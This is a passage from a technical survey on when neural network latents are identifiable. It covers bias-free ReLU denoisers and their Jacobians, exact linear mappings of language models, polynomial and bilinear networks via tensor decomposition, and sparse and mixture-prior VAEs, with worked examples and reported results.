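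On 2,780 real cancer genomes, however, VAE-MS had the lowest reconstruction error on held-out patients. Its mean squared error was 1,718, compared with 53,014 for SigneR and more than 200,000 for the other two methods. The true signatures of these tumours are unknown, and a low reconstruction error did not guarantee accurate signatures in the simulation, where SigProfilerExtractor had a much higher held-out error than VAE-MS but found signatures closer to the truth.

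## What removing biases does in deep networks

In a linear autoencoder, fixing the biases at zero stops the latents from shifting. The match between non-negative autoencoders and convex NMF also depends on zero biases. In a deep ReLU network, the same restriction makes the output scale with the input, and the output for any given input is exactly a matrix times that input. Some researchers consider bias-free networks more interpretable for this reason, but this property alone doesn't determine the latents.

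### Scaling the input of a ReLU network

A bias-free ReLU network with $L$ layers computes

$$f(x)=W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1x)).$$

Multiplying a number by a positive constant $a$ doesn't change its sign, so $\sigma(at)=a\,\sigma(t)$. The factor $a$ therefore passes through every layer, and

$$f(ax)=a\,f(x).$$

Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree one. Differentiating both sides with respect to $a$ and setting $a=1$ gives

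$$J(x)\,x=f(x),$$

where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. (This can fail at inputs where some neuron's weighted sum is exactly zero, because the derivative may not exist there.) With biases, the same calculation leaves a remainder, $f(x)=J(x)\,x+b(x)$. The remainder $b(x)$ depends on which neurons are active, so it varies with the input even though the biases are constants.

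For example, take the network $f(x)=\sigma(x_1+x_2-1)+2\sigma(x_1-x_2)$, and compare it with the same network without the $-1$.

| Network | Input | Output | Jacobian | Jacobian times input | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the bias | $(2,1)$ | 4 | $(3,-1)$ | 5 | $-1$ |
| with the bias | $(0.4,0.2)$ | 0.4 | $(2,-2)$ | 0.4 | 0 |
| without it | $(2,1)$ | 5 | $(3,-1)$ | 5 | 0 |
| without it | $(0.4,0.2)$ | 1 | $(3,-1)$ | 1 | 0 |

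Shrinking the input to a fifth of its size switches off the first neuron in the network with the bias, which changes that network's Jacobian and remainder. In the bias-free network, the same neurons stay active and the output also shrinks to a fifth. Arcadia Science (2025) attributes the discovery of this property to *Analysis of deep neural networks with the extended data Jacobian matrix*.

The hidden layers of a bias-free ReLU network also scale with the input, which restricts how the latents of two such networks can differ. If $z'=m(z)$ relates them, then $m(az)=a\,m(z)$. This rules out adding a constant to a latent or replacing $z_2$ with $z_2+z_1^2$, as in the earlier example of a dot's width and brightness. It still allows replacing $z_2$ with $z_2+|z_1|$. A bias-free ReLU network can compute $|z_1|$ as $\sigma(z_1)+\sigma(-z_1)$, so a decoder with one more layer can subtract it again.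 The latents can therefore still mix nonlinearly without further restrictions.

### Denoising photographs without biases

The best-known use of bias-free networks is in image denoising. In *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues trained networks to remove Gaussian noise added to photographs. For a noisy image $y$, an ordinary ReLU network computes $f(y)=A_yy+b_y$, where $A_y$ is the Jacobian and $b_y$ the remainder. The remainder was small at the noise levels used in training. At higher levels it grew sharply, and the networks no longer removed most of the noise.

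They then removed every additive constant from four different architectures, including the constants in the normalisation layers. In one comparison, they trained a network with biases and one without on noise with standard deviations from 0 to 10, where pixel values range from 0 to 255. At a noise level of 90, the network with biases did poorly, while the bias-free one matched the best denoisers of the time. The other architectures and training ranges showed the same pattern.

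Homogeneity explains part of this result. Dividing an image with noise of 90 by nine gives a darker, fainter image with noise of 10, and the bias-free network denoises both equally well relative to their scale. For this network, handling an unfamiliar noise level is therefore equivalent to handling an unfamiliar contrast at a familiar noise level. Photographs contain many faint patches, such as sky and shadow, so the network may well have learned to handle low contrast during training. Mohan and colleagues say only that biases prevent the generalisation and that removing them allows it. When they blurred the images as well as adding noise, bias-free networks generalised to new noise levels but not to new amounts of blur.

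Biases seem to matter little inside the training range. In *Classification-Denoising Networks*, Thiry and Guth (2024) trained a single network to classify and denoise small images with noise levels from 1 to 100. Restoring the biases improved the denoising score by 0.03 to 0.05 decibels, cutting the squared error by about 1%. They also describe their bias-free denoiser as locally linear, but the argument above doesn't apply exactly to it because it uses the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Doubling the GELU's input from 1 to 2 raises its output from 0.84 to 1.95, instead of doubling it to 1.68.

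### What the Jacobian of a denoiser looks like

A bias-free ReLU denoiser computes $f(y)=A_yy$, so each row of $A_y$ contains the weights the network uses to average the noisy pixels into an estimate of one clean pixel. Mohan and colleagues found that in their networks these rows summed to one and adapted to the image. In a uniform region, the network averaged over a wide area, and near an edge it averaged along the edge without crossing it. With more noise, it averaged over larger areas.

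They also computed the singular value decomposition $A_y=USV^\top$ for ten photographs. Most of the singular values were close to zero, and for the rest, the left and right singular vectors were nearly the same. The network therefore approximately projects the noisy image onto a small subspace. The singular vectors in this subspace resembled features of the clean image, and those with singular values near zero looked like noise.

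Mohan and colleagues measured the dimension $d$ of the subspace by the sum of the squared singular values. It was far below the 1,600 dimensions of a 40-by-40 patch, and it fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sigma$ as the noise level $\sigma$ rose. The subspace still contained almost all of the clean image. Most of the error therefore comes from the noise that survives the projection, which has a total variance of about

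$$\sigma^2d\approx\sigma^2\cdot\frac{c}{\sigma}=c\,\sigma,$$

for some constant $c$. Doubling the noise level roughly doubles the squared error, whereas it would quadruple the error of a projection onto a fixed subspace.

### Learned bases and optimal bases

These subspaces look sensible, but nobody knows the best possible one for photographs. In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues therefore trained bias-free denoisers on artificial images for which the best basis is at least partly known from theory.

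The best possible denoiser outputs the average of all clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by their probability. Its Jacobian is

$$\nabla f^*(y)=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x\mid y),$$

the covariance of those clean images divided by the noise variance. The eigenvectors of this Jacobian are thus the principal directions that PCA would find among the clean images compatible with $y$. A trained network's Jacobian is also nearly symmetric, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues write its output in terms of the Jacobian's eigenvectors $e_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

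$$f(y)=\lambda_1c_1e_1+\lambda_2c_2e_2+\cdots,\qquad c_k=e_k^\top y.$$

The network expresses the noisy image in the basis of eigenvectors and multiplies each coordinate $c_k$ by a shrinkage factor $\lambda_k$. Both the basis and the factors depend on $y$. For face images, the eigenvectors were wave patterns that followed the contours of the face and filled the smooth areas between them, and their frequency was higher where $\lambda_k$ was smaller. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis.

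| Training images | Theoretical optimum | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|
| smooth regions separated by smooth contours | "bandlets", waves that follow the contours | similar but more flexible waves, with an error close to the optimal rate |
| discs of varying position, size and brightness | five directions, one for each way the images vary | the five directions and additional waves, with too large an error at low noise |
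| faces with their pixels shuffled in a fixed order | a basis without waves | much worse denoising than on ordinary faces |

The first test compares how fast the networks' errors fall as the noise shrinks with the best possible rate. If $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the regions and contours, the lowest achievable error falls as $\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ when the noise level $\sigma$ becomes small. The networks' errors fell at close to this rate for several values of $\alpha$.

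The discs are more revealing because waves are not the best basis for them. A disc image varies in five ways (two coordinates of position, the size, and the brightness of the disc and of the background). At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only these five directions and has an error of $5\sigma^2$. The network's first five eigenvectors closely matched these directions, but it also kept some waves along the edge of the disc and in the background. The number of waves grew as the noise fell, so the error shrank more slowly than $\sigma^2$. These waves come from the network rather than the data, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues suggest that they arise from the convolutions, which apply the same filters everywhere in the image, combined with the ReLUs. The researchers removed the biases to make the Jacobian analysis exact, and didn't test whether networks with biases also keep these waves.

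In another experiment, they trained two denoisers on separate sets of 100,000 faces and generated new images with each from the same random noise. The two networks produced nearly identical faces. With 100 training images or fewer, each network mostly reproduced the images it had seen. The result with 100,000 faces is strong agreement between runs, but it concerns the function from noisy to clean images, not the hidden layers. Networks with the same preference for waves could also agree on superfluous directions, like those the networks learned for the discs.

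### A language model's output as a linear map

Language models are not ReLU networks, but many open-weight models also have linear layers without biases. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses this to write a model's output for one text as a sum of matrix products. The model converts each token of the text (a word or part of one) into an embedding vector $x_i$, and computes from these vectors an output vector $y$ that determines the next token. Golden finds matrices $J_i^+$ such that

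$$y=\sum_iJ_i^+x_i.$$

The ordinary Jacobian doesn't achieve this, because three of the model's operations are nonlinear in a way that breaks the scaling property. In each operation, Golden holds one factor constant at its value for the given text and differentiates only the rest.

| Operation | Formula | What Golden holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| normalisation | $x/\sqrt{\mathrm{var}(x)}$ | the variance |
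| gated activation, such as Swish | $t\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta t)$ | the sigmoid factor, or "gate" |
| attention, which combines information from different tokens | $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$ | the softmax weights on the tokens |

With $\beta=1$, for example, Swish maps $t=1$ to 0.731. Its true slope there is 0.928, so multiplying the slope by the input gives the wrong output. With the gate fixed at $\mathrm{sigmoid}(1)=0.731$, the slope is 0.731 and the product equals the output. Applying this method throughout the model, Golden reproduced the outputs of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, with a relative error below $10^{-13}$.

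The match is exact only at that one input. If $t$ rises to 1.1, Swish gives 0.825, while the fixed gate predicts 0.804 and the ordinary derivative predicts 0.824. Golden's matrices therefore do not show how the output responds to small changes in the text's embeddings. In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), Golden notes that the matrices are extremely different a short distance from the input, but says this may matter less for language models, whose inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens.

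The model's function also doesn't determine the matrices. For a single vector of length $d$, reproducing the output imposes $d$ equations on the $d^2$ entries of a matrix. Suppose a unit computes $x_1x_2$ and the input is $(2,3)$. If we hold $x_1$ fixed, the linear map is $(0,2)$, and if we hold $x_2$ fixed, it is $(3,0)$. Both give the correct output of 6. The same choice arises in Llama 3, whose activation multiplies $\mathrm{Swish}(Wx)$ by $Zx$. Golden holds the first factor fixed, but holding $Zx$ and the sigmoid in Swish fixed would be equally exact. A ReLU network leaves no such choice, because its Jacobian has to give the right output throughout a region around the input.

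Golden interprets the matrices through their singular vectors. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". A few singular vectors account for almost all of each matrix. The leading output vectors correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". The leading input vectors correspond to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words that have no clear relation to the text.

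### A basis that changes with every input

Even where the Jacobian is exact and unique, its singular vectors can change from one image to another, so they are not a fixed set of latents. A denoiser's first coordinate $c_1$ is a function of the image, but it might measure a wave along a cheek in one photograph and a wave along a hat in another, so comparing its values across photographs would mean little. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their interpretations as "very local" because small changes to an image switch neurons on or off, which alters the linear map.

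The Jacobian, however, avoids the problem of identifiability because it depends only on the function that a network computes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same Jacobian for the same image, even if one network's hidden neurons are a mixed, rescaled or reordered version of the other's. For the same reason, we can't use the Jacobian to determine what a hidden neuron represents.

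*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) combines the Jacobians for many inputs into one basis for each hidden layer, working backwards from the output. The method first runs PCA on the layer's values over a data set, drops the directions with almost no variance, and rescales the others to a variance of one. It then computes the Jacobian of the following layer with respect to this layer for every input, and stacks the results into one tall matrix. The right singular vectors of that matrix form the basis, ordered by how strongly each direction affects the following layer. This removes directions that vary a lot but have no effect on the following layer, which PCA alone can't do.

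In a small image classifier, interactions between layers were sparser in this basis than in the PCA basis. In GPT2-small, an early language model with 85 million parameters, this gain mostly disappeared. The first four directions in a middle layer tracked a token's position in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues examined a random sample of the other directions and found them about as hard to interpret as principal components. They suspect that their method fails because a language model represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so no basis of this kind can separate the features.

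There is also a little evidence that the matrix computed for one input can be useful for others. In the earlier version of the paper, Golden computed a middle layer's matrices for the text "The Golden Gate" and applied them to the embeddings of unrelated texts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden calls these pilot results and gives one example for each of three models. Steering text towards one subject is also still far from identifying a set of latents.

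### Quadratic networks with one output and with two

For some other activations, a bias-free network does determine its latents. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks in which each neuron raises its weighted sum to a fixed power $r$. With one hidden layer, such a network computes $W_2(W_1x)^r$, where the power applies to each entry.

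Removing the biases is not enough when $r=2$ and there is only one output. For any angle $\theta$,

$$x_1^2+x_2^2=(\cos\theta\,x_1-\sin\theta\,x_2)^2+(\sin\theta\,x_1+\cos\theta\,x_2)^2,$$

because the cross terms cancel. Every angle gives another network with two hidden neurons and the same output. For the input $(1,0)$, the latents are $(1,0)$ if $\theta=0$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ if $\theta=45°$. This is essentially the rotation problem of factor analysis. The output is a quadratic form with a symmetric matrix of coefficients, and there are infinitely many ways to write such a matrix as a sum of two squares.

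A second output can remove the rotation. Usevich and colleagues use the example of a quadratic network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. It is unique, up to the scale and order of the neurons, if $W_2$ is invertible and the two rows of $W_1$ are not proportional. Suppose the outputs are

$$p_1=(x_1+x_3)^2+x_2^2,\qquad p_2=(x_1+x_3)^2-x_2^2.$$

Half the sum of $p_1$ and $p_2$ is $(x_1+x_3)^2$, and half their difference is $x_2^2$. The only combinations $c_1p_1+c_2p_2$ that are multiples of a single square are multiples of these two. In any other network with two hidden neurons and the same outputs, $W_2$ must also be invertible because $p_1$ and $p_2$ are not proportional, so each squared neuron is a combination of $p_1$ and $p_2$. Its latents must therefore be $(x_1+x_3)^2$ and $x_2^2$, up to scale and order. The scale remains free because multiplying a neuron's input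 weights by $\alpha$ and dividing its output weights by $\alpha^2$ leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

### Tensors and the condition on degree and widths

The general version of this argument uses tensors, which are arrays with any number of indices. For a quadratic network, we can arrange the coefficients of all the outputs in an array with three indices,

$$T_{ikl}=\sum_{j}(W_2)_{ij}(W_1)_{jk}(W_1)_{jl},$$

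where $i$ is the output, $k$ and $l$ are inputs, and $j$ runs over the hidden neurons. Each neuron contributes one term that is a product of vectors. Finding the network from its function thus means decomposing the tensor into the smallest possible number of such products. With a single output, $T$ is just a matrix, and matrices have many decompositions. Tensors with three or more indices often have only one, and a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal gives sufficient conditions for this.

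From Kruskal's theorem, Usevich and colleagues derive a condition for a bias-free network with $d_0$ inputs, $d_1$ hidden neurons and $d_2$ outputs, where $d_0$ and $d_1$ are at least two. For almost all weights, the network is unique up to scale and order if $r\ge2$ and

$$r\ge\frac{2d_1-\min(d_1,d_2)}{\min(d_0,d_1)-1}.$$

"Almost all" excludes special cases such as two neurons with proportional weights.

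| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Outputs | Degree that guarantees uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

More hidden neurons require a higher degree, because a polynomial of low degree has too few coefficients to determine them all. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and stronger theorems on tensors lower some of the degrees it requires. However, a quadratic network with three inputs can never be identifiable with more than six hidden neurons, because a quadratic form in three variables has only six coefficients.

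The hidden layers also have to be no wider than the function needs. If we add even one extra neuron to any of them, infinitely many networks of the new size compute the same function. Large trained networks often have redundant neurons, so the theorem may not apply to them even when their architecture satisfies the condition.

### From pairs of layers to deep networks

Usevich and colleagues prove that checking each pair of consecutive layers is enough to show that a deep network is identifiable. Let $d_0,\dots,d_L$ be the widths of the layers. For each hidden layer $\ell$, consider a network with one hidden layer of width $d_\ell$, with $d_{\ell+1}$ outputs, and with as many inputs as the narrowest layer before layer $\ell$. If all these small networks are identifiable, so is the deep one. The narrowest earlier layer sets the number of inputs because it limits the information that reaches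 layer $\ell$.

The conclusion is somewhat weaker than for one hidden layer. It guarantees only that, for almost all weights, finitely many different networks compute the same function, apart from changes of scale and order. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that there is just one, but show that this can't hold for every choice of weights. Their example has two inputs, two hidden layers of two squared neurons each, and the outputs

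$$(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2\quad\text{and}\quad(x_1^2-x_2^2)^2.$$

One network has $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ as its first hidden layer. Another has $(x_1+x_2)^2$ and $(x_1-x_2)^2$. The second network uses these to compute $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $2x_1x_2$, then obtains the second output as $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2-(2x_1x_2)^2$. Each pair of layers is unique on its own, but the two networks' first hidden layers represent different things.

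Two kinds of architecture satisfy the conditions easily. If no layer is wider than the one before it, and all except possibly the output layer have at least two neurons, squaring is enough, except that a single output requires a third power in the last hidden layer. For an autoencoder that narrows to a bottleneck of $d_b\ge2$ latents and widens again, squaring is enough up to and including the bottleneck, and each later hidden layer needs $d_\ell\le r_\ell(d_b-1)$. With five latents and squared neurons, the decoder's hidden layers can have up to eight neurons each. (A stronger tensor theorem raises this to ten.)

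Linear autoencoders allow any invertible mixing of the latents at the bottleneck, and the same mixing would be possible here without an activation at that layer. The improvement comes from the power activation. It is applied to each latent separately before the decoder can combine them, which prevents the decoder from undoing a mixture.

### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer replaces the square with a product of two different weighted sums, so hidden neuron $j$ computes $(w_j\cdot x)(v_j\cdot x)$. Each output is a weighted sum of these products. Removing the Swish from the gated activation used in some language models gives this layer. Without biases, the layer satisfies $f(ax)=a^2f(x)$, so its Jacobian times its input is twice its output.

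If $p_j$ are the weights of one output, that output equals $x^\top Qx$ with the symmetric matrix

$$Q=\frac12\sum_jp_j\,(w_jv_j^\top+v_jw_j^\top).$$

The function determines $Q$ completely, whichever neurons produced it. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2025) interprets such layers through the eigenvectors of these matrices. These eigenvectors have a clear advantage over the singular vectors of a Jacobian, because $Q$ is the same for every input. They are also unique up to sign if the eigenvalues all differ.

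But the eigenvectors are generally not the weights of the neurons. They are unique because we require them to be orthogonal, as in PCA. Take two outputs built from the same two squares, which are bilinear neurons with $w_j=v_j$,

$$p_1=x_1^2+(x_1+x_2)^2,\qquad p_2=x_1^2-(x_1+x_2)^2.$$

The eigenvectors for $p_1$ are $(0.85,0.53)$ and $(-0.53,0.85)$, and those for $p_2$ are $(0.85,-0.53)$ and $(0.53,0.85)$. Neither pair matches the neurons, whose weights point along $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the two outputs share no eigenvectors. The tensor decomposition uses both outputs together and recovers the neurons. An analyst could reasonably prefer the eigenvectors for studying what one output responds to, but needs the decomposition to find a common set of latents for all the outputs.

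With $w_j\neq v_j$, the theorem for squared neurons no longer applies directly. We can write each product as a difference of two squares,

$$(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=\tfrac14\bigl((w+v)\cdot x\bigr)^2-\tfrac14\bigl((w-v)\cdot x\bigr)^2,$$

but doubling $w$ and halving $v$ changes both squares and leaves the product as it was. The squares are therefore never unique, even when the products are.

### Biases as weights on a constant input

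Any ReLU or polynomial network with biases is also a network without biases that has one additional input, always equal to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite each layer as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\z'\end{pmatrix}=\sigma\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\b&W\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\z\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

The first row passes the constant on to the next layer, and the biases $b$ become ordinary weights on it. In the small ReLU network at the start of this section, the Jacobian at $(2,1)$ becomes $(3,-1,-1)$, and its product with $(2,1,1)$ is the correct output of 4. The remainder is now the contribution of the constant input. Including the constant therefore gives an exact linear description without removing the biases.

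If biases are just weights, removing them can't be what makes a network identifiable. The polynomial networks bear this out. The network for $x_1^2+x_2^2$ has no biases and is not identifiable, while Usevich and colleagues prove that many networks with biases are. Without biases, a degree of $2d_\ell-1$ in each hidden layer is always enough, provided that every layer except possibly the output has at least two neurons. With biases, the corresponding figure is $2d_\ell+1$. Networks whose layers never widen need only squares in both cases, except that a single output requires a higher degree. (The results with biases need their own proof, because the rewriting fixes some weights at 0 and 1, and a theorem about almost all weights says nothing about such special values.)

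Biases do less harm here than in a linear autoencoder because the activation prevents the next layer from undoing a shift. Adding $c$ to a neuron's weighted sum $t$ changes its output from $t^2$ to $t^2+2ct+c^2$. The next layer can subtract $c^2$, but it generally can't remove $2ct$ because it doesn't receive $t$ separately.

Biases sometimes help identifiability, as the constant offset did in NMF. Suppose a layer has a single neuron, with output $s$. Without biases, every neuron in the next layer computes a multiple of the same power of $s$, so we can change how much each one contributes in infinitely many ways without changing the network's output. With biases, these neurons can compute functions of $s$ that aren't multiples of each other, and Usevich and colleagues show that such a network can be identifiable.

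Removing biases restricts which functions a network can compute, and whether this is desirable depends on the data. Halving the contrast of a photograph gives another valid photograph, so it makes sense for a denoiser's output to scale with its input. But the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, so a bias-free network given temperatures in Celsius can compute different functions of temperature than one given kelvins. A network with biases can adjust them to compensate for the shift in zero.

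## Restricting a nonlinear decoder

Even without biases, a deep ReLU decoder can undo some nonlinear mixtures of its latents, such as adding $|z_1|$ to $z_2$. To rule these out, researchers have restricted which measurements each latent affects, the shape of the decoder, or the angles between the latents' effects. Most of these restrictions also need an assumption about the latents' distribution.

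| Restriction on the decoder | Further assumption | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| two anchor measurements for each latent | both depend on the latent through the same function | the order of the latents and a separate function of each |
| piecewise linear and injective | the latents follow a Gaussian mixture | an affine map |
| piecewise linear and injective | as above, with latents independent within each cluster and suitably different variances | order, scale and shift |
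| Jacobian with orthogonal columns | independent latents | not fully known |

### Anchor measurements

Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, extend the anchor condition from factor analysis to neural networks. They give each measurement $x_j$ a mask $w_j$ with one entry per latent, and the decoder computes

$$x_j=f_j(w_{j1}z_1,\dots,w_{jK}z_K)+\text{noise}.$$

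If $w_{jk}=0$, latent $k$ cannot affect measurement $j$. The latents are Gaussian and may be correlated. Each latent needs at least two measurements that depend on it alone, through the same function. Here are two possible masks for five measurements (rows) and two latents (columns):

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\0&1\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\\1&1\\1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

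$W$ satisfies the condition, but $W'$ has no anchor for the second latent.

Anchors work because each is a noisy function of a single latent. If two optimal networks compute the first anchor as $f(z_1)$ and $f'(z_1')$, these must be equal. If both functions are also invertible, $z_1'$ is a function of $z_1$ alone.

To see what can go wrong with $W'$, suppose that apart from noise $x_1=x_2=z_1$, $x_3=x_4=\tfrac12z_1+z_2$ and $x_5=\tfrac12(z_1+z_2)$, where the latents are independent with variance one. Another network can replace $z_2$ with $z_2'=\tfrac12z_1+z_2$, which gives $x_3=x_4=z_2'$ and $x_5=\tfrac14z_1+\tfrac12z_2'$, the pattern of $W$. The two networks fit equally well, since the model allows the correlation of 0.45 between $z_1$ and $z_2'$. The second network has two anchors for each latent, even though the process generating the data does not. Finding anchors in a fitted model therefore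 doesn't show that its latents are the true ones.

The user doesn't need to know in advance which measurements are anchors, because Moran and colleagues prove that the covariances reveal them under two further conditions. The first is that an anchor covaries more strongly with another anchor of the same latent than with any other measurement. They show that this condition holds approximately for a wide ReLU decoder without biases and with independent Gaussian weights, though the weights of a trained network are rarely independent. The second is that each latent's variance exceeds its covariance with every other latent. For example, if every news article about sports also discussed politics, anchor words for the two topics would be equally correlated, making the topics impossible to separate.

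### The subset condition

Identifiability doesn't always require anchors. The subset condition, which Moran and Aragam trace to work on discrete latents, requires only that no latent's set of measurements lies within another's. $W'$ fails this condition because every measurement that depends on $z_2$ also depends on $z_1$. With two latents, the condition implies an anchor for each, but with three it can hold without any anchors. For example, it holds if $x_1$ and $x_2$ depend on $z_1$ and $z_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ on $z_2$ and $z_3$, and $x_5$ and $x_6$ on $z_1$ and $z_3$.

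To see why this can be enough, suppose there is no noise, the mask is known, the latents can take any combination of values, and each pair of measurements determines its two latents. In another network with the same mask and outputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$ determine $z_1'$, so $z_1'$ depends only on $z_1$ and $z_2$. But $x_5$ and $x_6$ also determine $z_1'$, so it depends only on $z_1$ and $z_3$. So $z_1'$ must be a function of $z_1$ alone, and the same argument applies to the other two latents. One measurement per pair would not be enough. In a linear decoder with three measurements and correlated latents, almost any other weights with the same zeros would fit equally well.

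### Experiments with sparse decoders

Moran and colleagues turn their model into a sparse VAE, which learns the mask during training under a prior that pushes most entries close to zero. They first tested it on 1,000 observations of seven measurements,

$$(z_1,\;2z_1,\;3z_1^2,\;4z_2,\;5z_2,\;6\sin z_2,\;7z_1z_2),$$

with noise of variance 0.5 and a correlation of 0.6 between the latents. (Strictly, $z_1$ and $2z_1$ are the same function only after rescaling.) They gave the sparse VAE and an ordinary VAE five latents each. The sparse VAE switched off three and recovered the other two, while the ordinary VAE recovered $z_2$ fairly well but not $z_1$.

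They then varied the correlation from 0 to 0.8, with 25 data sets per value. The sparse VAE recovered the latents better than the ordinary VAE at every value, but its recovery worsened above 0.4. The theorem allows any correlation below 1 here, so the decline probably comes from limited data, imperfect training, or the prior, which treated the latents as independent. Weakening the preference for sparse masks made recovery only slightly worse, because the learned masks tended to be sparse anyway.

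On real data they measured prediction, since the true latents are unknown.

| Data | Measure | Sparse VAE | VAE | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 users' ratings of 300 films | negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 170.9 | 175.9 | 198.6 |
| 500 word counts in about 10,000 abstracts | negative log-likelihood | 245.0 | 252.6 | 267.2 |
| 558 genes in 3,005 mouse brain cells | accuracy in predicting cell type | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

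The learned mask is easy to read. The four films with the largest mask entries for one latent were all science fiction, and those for another were all animated children's films. NMF found similar groups, so the sparse VAE's advantage on these data is mainly in prediction. The sparse VAE is slower to train because it runs the decoder once for every measurement. A fixed mask only makes sense if a measurement means the same thing in every observation, which is true of a gene but not of a pixel.

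### Masks and priors from biological pathways

Biologists can also fix the mask in advance using pathways, which are sets of genes known to act together. *A variational autoencoder trained with priors from canonical pathways* (Liu, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2024) cites two methods, by Zhao and by Lotfollahi, that use pathway definitions to constrain the decoder.

For a decoder like this, a user can check the subset condition before training using only the gene lists. If all the genes in one pathway also belong to another, the smaller pathway's latent can absorb part of the larger one's, just as $z_2$ absorbed part of $z_1$ above. But the check can't show that the lists are right. If a pathway affects a gene missing from its list, the decoder has to attribute that effect to another pathway.

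Liu and colleagues keep the decoder fully connected and put the pathways into the prior. They assign each of 50 latents to a pathway and set the latent's prior mean for each tissue sample to the average expression of that pathway's genes in the sample. They trained and tested their models on 27,887 samples covering 23,375 genes. In some models, they multiplied the penalty for departing from the prior by 250.

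| Model | Penalty multiplied by | Reconstruction loss | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | – | 2,675 | – |
| VAE, standard prior | 1 | 2,781 | 184.5 |
| VAE, pathway prior | 1 | 2,759 | 160.3 |
| VAE, standard prior | 250 | 5,900 | 7.4 |
| VAE, pathway prior | 250 | 5,740 | 8.1 |

Using pathways in the prior did not worsen the reconstruction, but the heavier penalty doubled the loss. A divergence of 8.1 is about 0.16 per latent, which corresponds to a shift of 0.57 prior standard deviations if the variances match. These latents therefore stay close to averages that Liu and colleagues could compute without a network. They are reproducible and easy to name mostly because the prior fixes them in advance. With the ordinary penalty, the latents can move further from the averages, and the fully connected decoder does not prevent them from mixing pathways.

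### Piecewise-linear decoders with mixture priors

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) restricts the form of the decoder's function instead of masking its connections. It assumes that the decoder is piecewise affine, like any ReLU network, and that the latents follow a Gaussian mixture, so each observation's latents come from one of several Gaussian clusters.

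Both assumptions are necessary. An arbitrary decoder can convert the latents of one mixture into those of any other, and with an arbitrary latent distribution, a second piecewise-linear decoder can produce the same data from different latents. To see how the assumptions work together, suppose two injective decoders give the same data. Around almost any data point, both are affine, so an affine map relates their latents there. The density of a Gaussian mixture in any small region determines its density everywhere, so this map must turn the whole of one latent distribution into the other. This rules out adding $|z_1|$ to $z_2$, because the new latents would no longer follow a Gaussian mixture.

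If there is only one cluster, as in an ordinary VAE, rotations remain possible, but more clusters can rule them out. In the earlier example for iVAE, a change in variances between two time segments excluded a 45-degree rotation. Two clusters with the variances of those two segments also exclude it, even if it is unknown which cluster each observation belongs to. In general, only the order, scale and shift of the latents remain undetermined if the latents are independent within each cluster and there are two clusters between which every latent's variance changes by a different factor.

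Each cluster may be a combination of several discrete variables, such as cell type and treatment. To recover these variables as well, Kivva and colleagues use a version of the subset condition in which no discrete variable's set of affected latents lies within another's. Recovering the continuous latents doesn't require this condition.

In 50 small simulations, the true parameters were always the unique best fit, even in some cases where the assumed number of clusters was wrong. Kivva and colleagues also trained a mixture VAE ten times on MNIST. The MCC between runs was 0.70 when they compared individual latents and 0.91 after they aligned the runs with an affine map. The runs agreed fairly well with one another, but this does not show whether any of them found the true latents.

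A user can choose a ReLU decoder and a mixture prior, but the theorem also requires the data to come from a process of this form. A good fit is no evidence that they do, because these models can approximate any distribution given enough clusters or a large enough network. The theorem concerns the likelihood, whereas VAEs maximise a lower bound on it.

### Decoders with folds and jumps

Injectivity matters because a non-injective decoder can map different latent mixtures to the same data distribution. For example, if $f(z)=|z|$ and the latent mixture has three equally likely clusters with the same variance, centres at $-2$, $-1$ and $3$ give the same data distribution as centres at $-2$, $1$ and $3$, but no affine map turns one mixture into the other.

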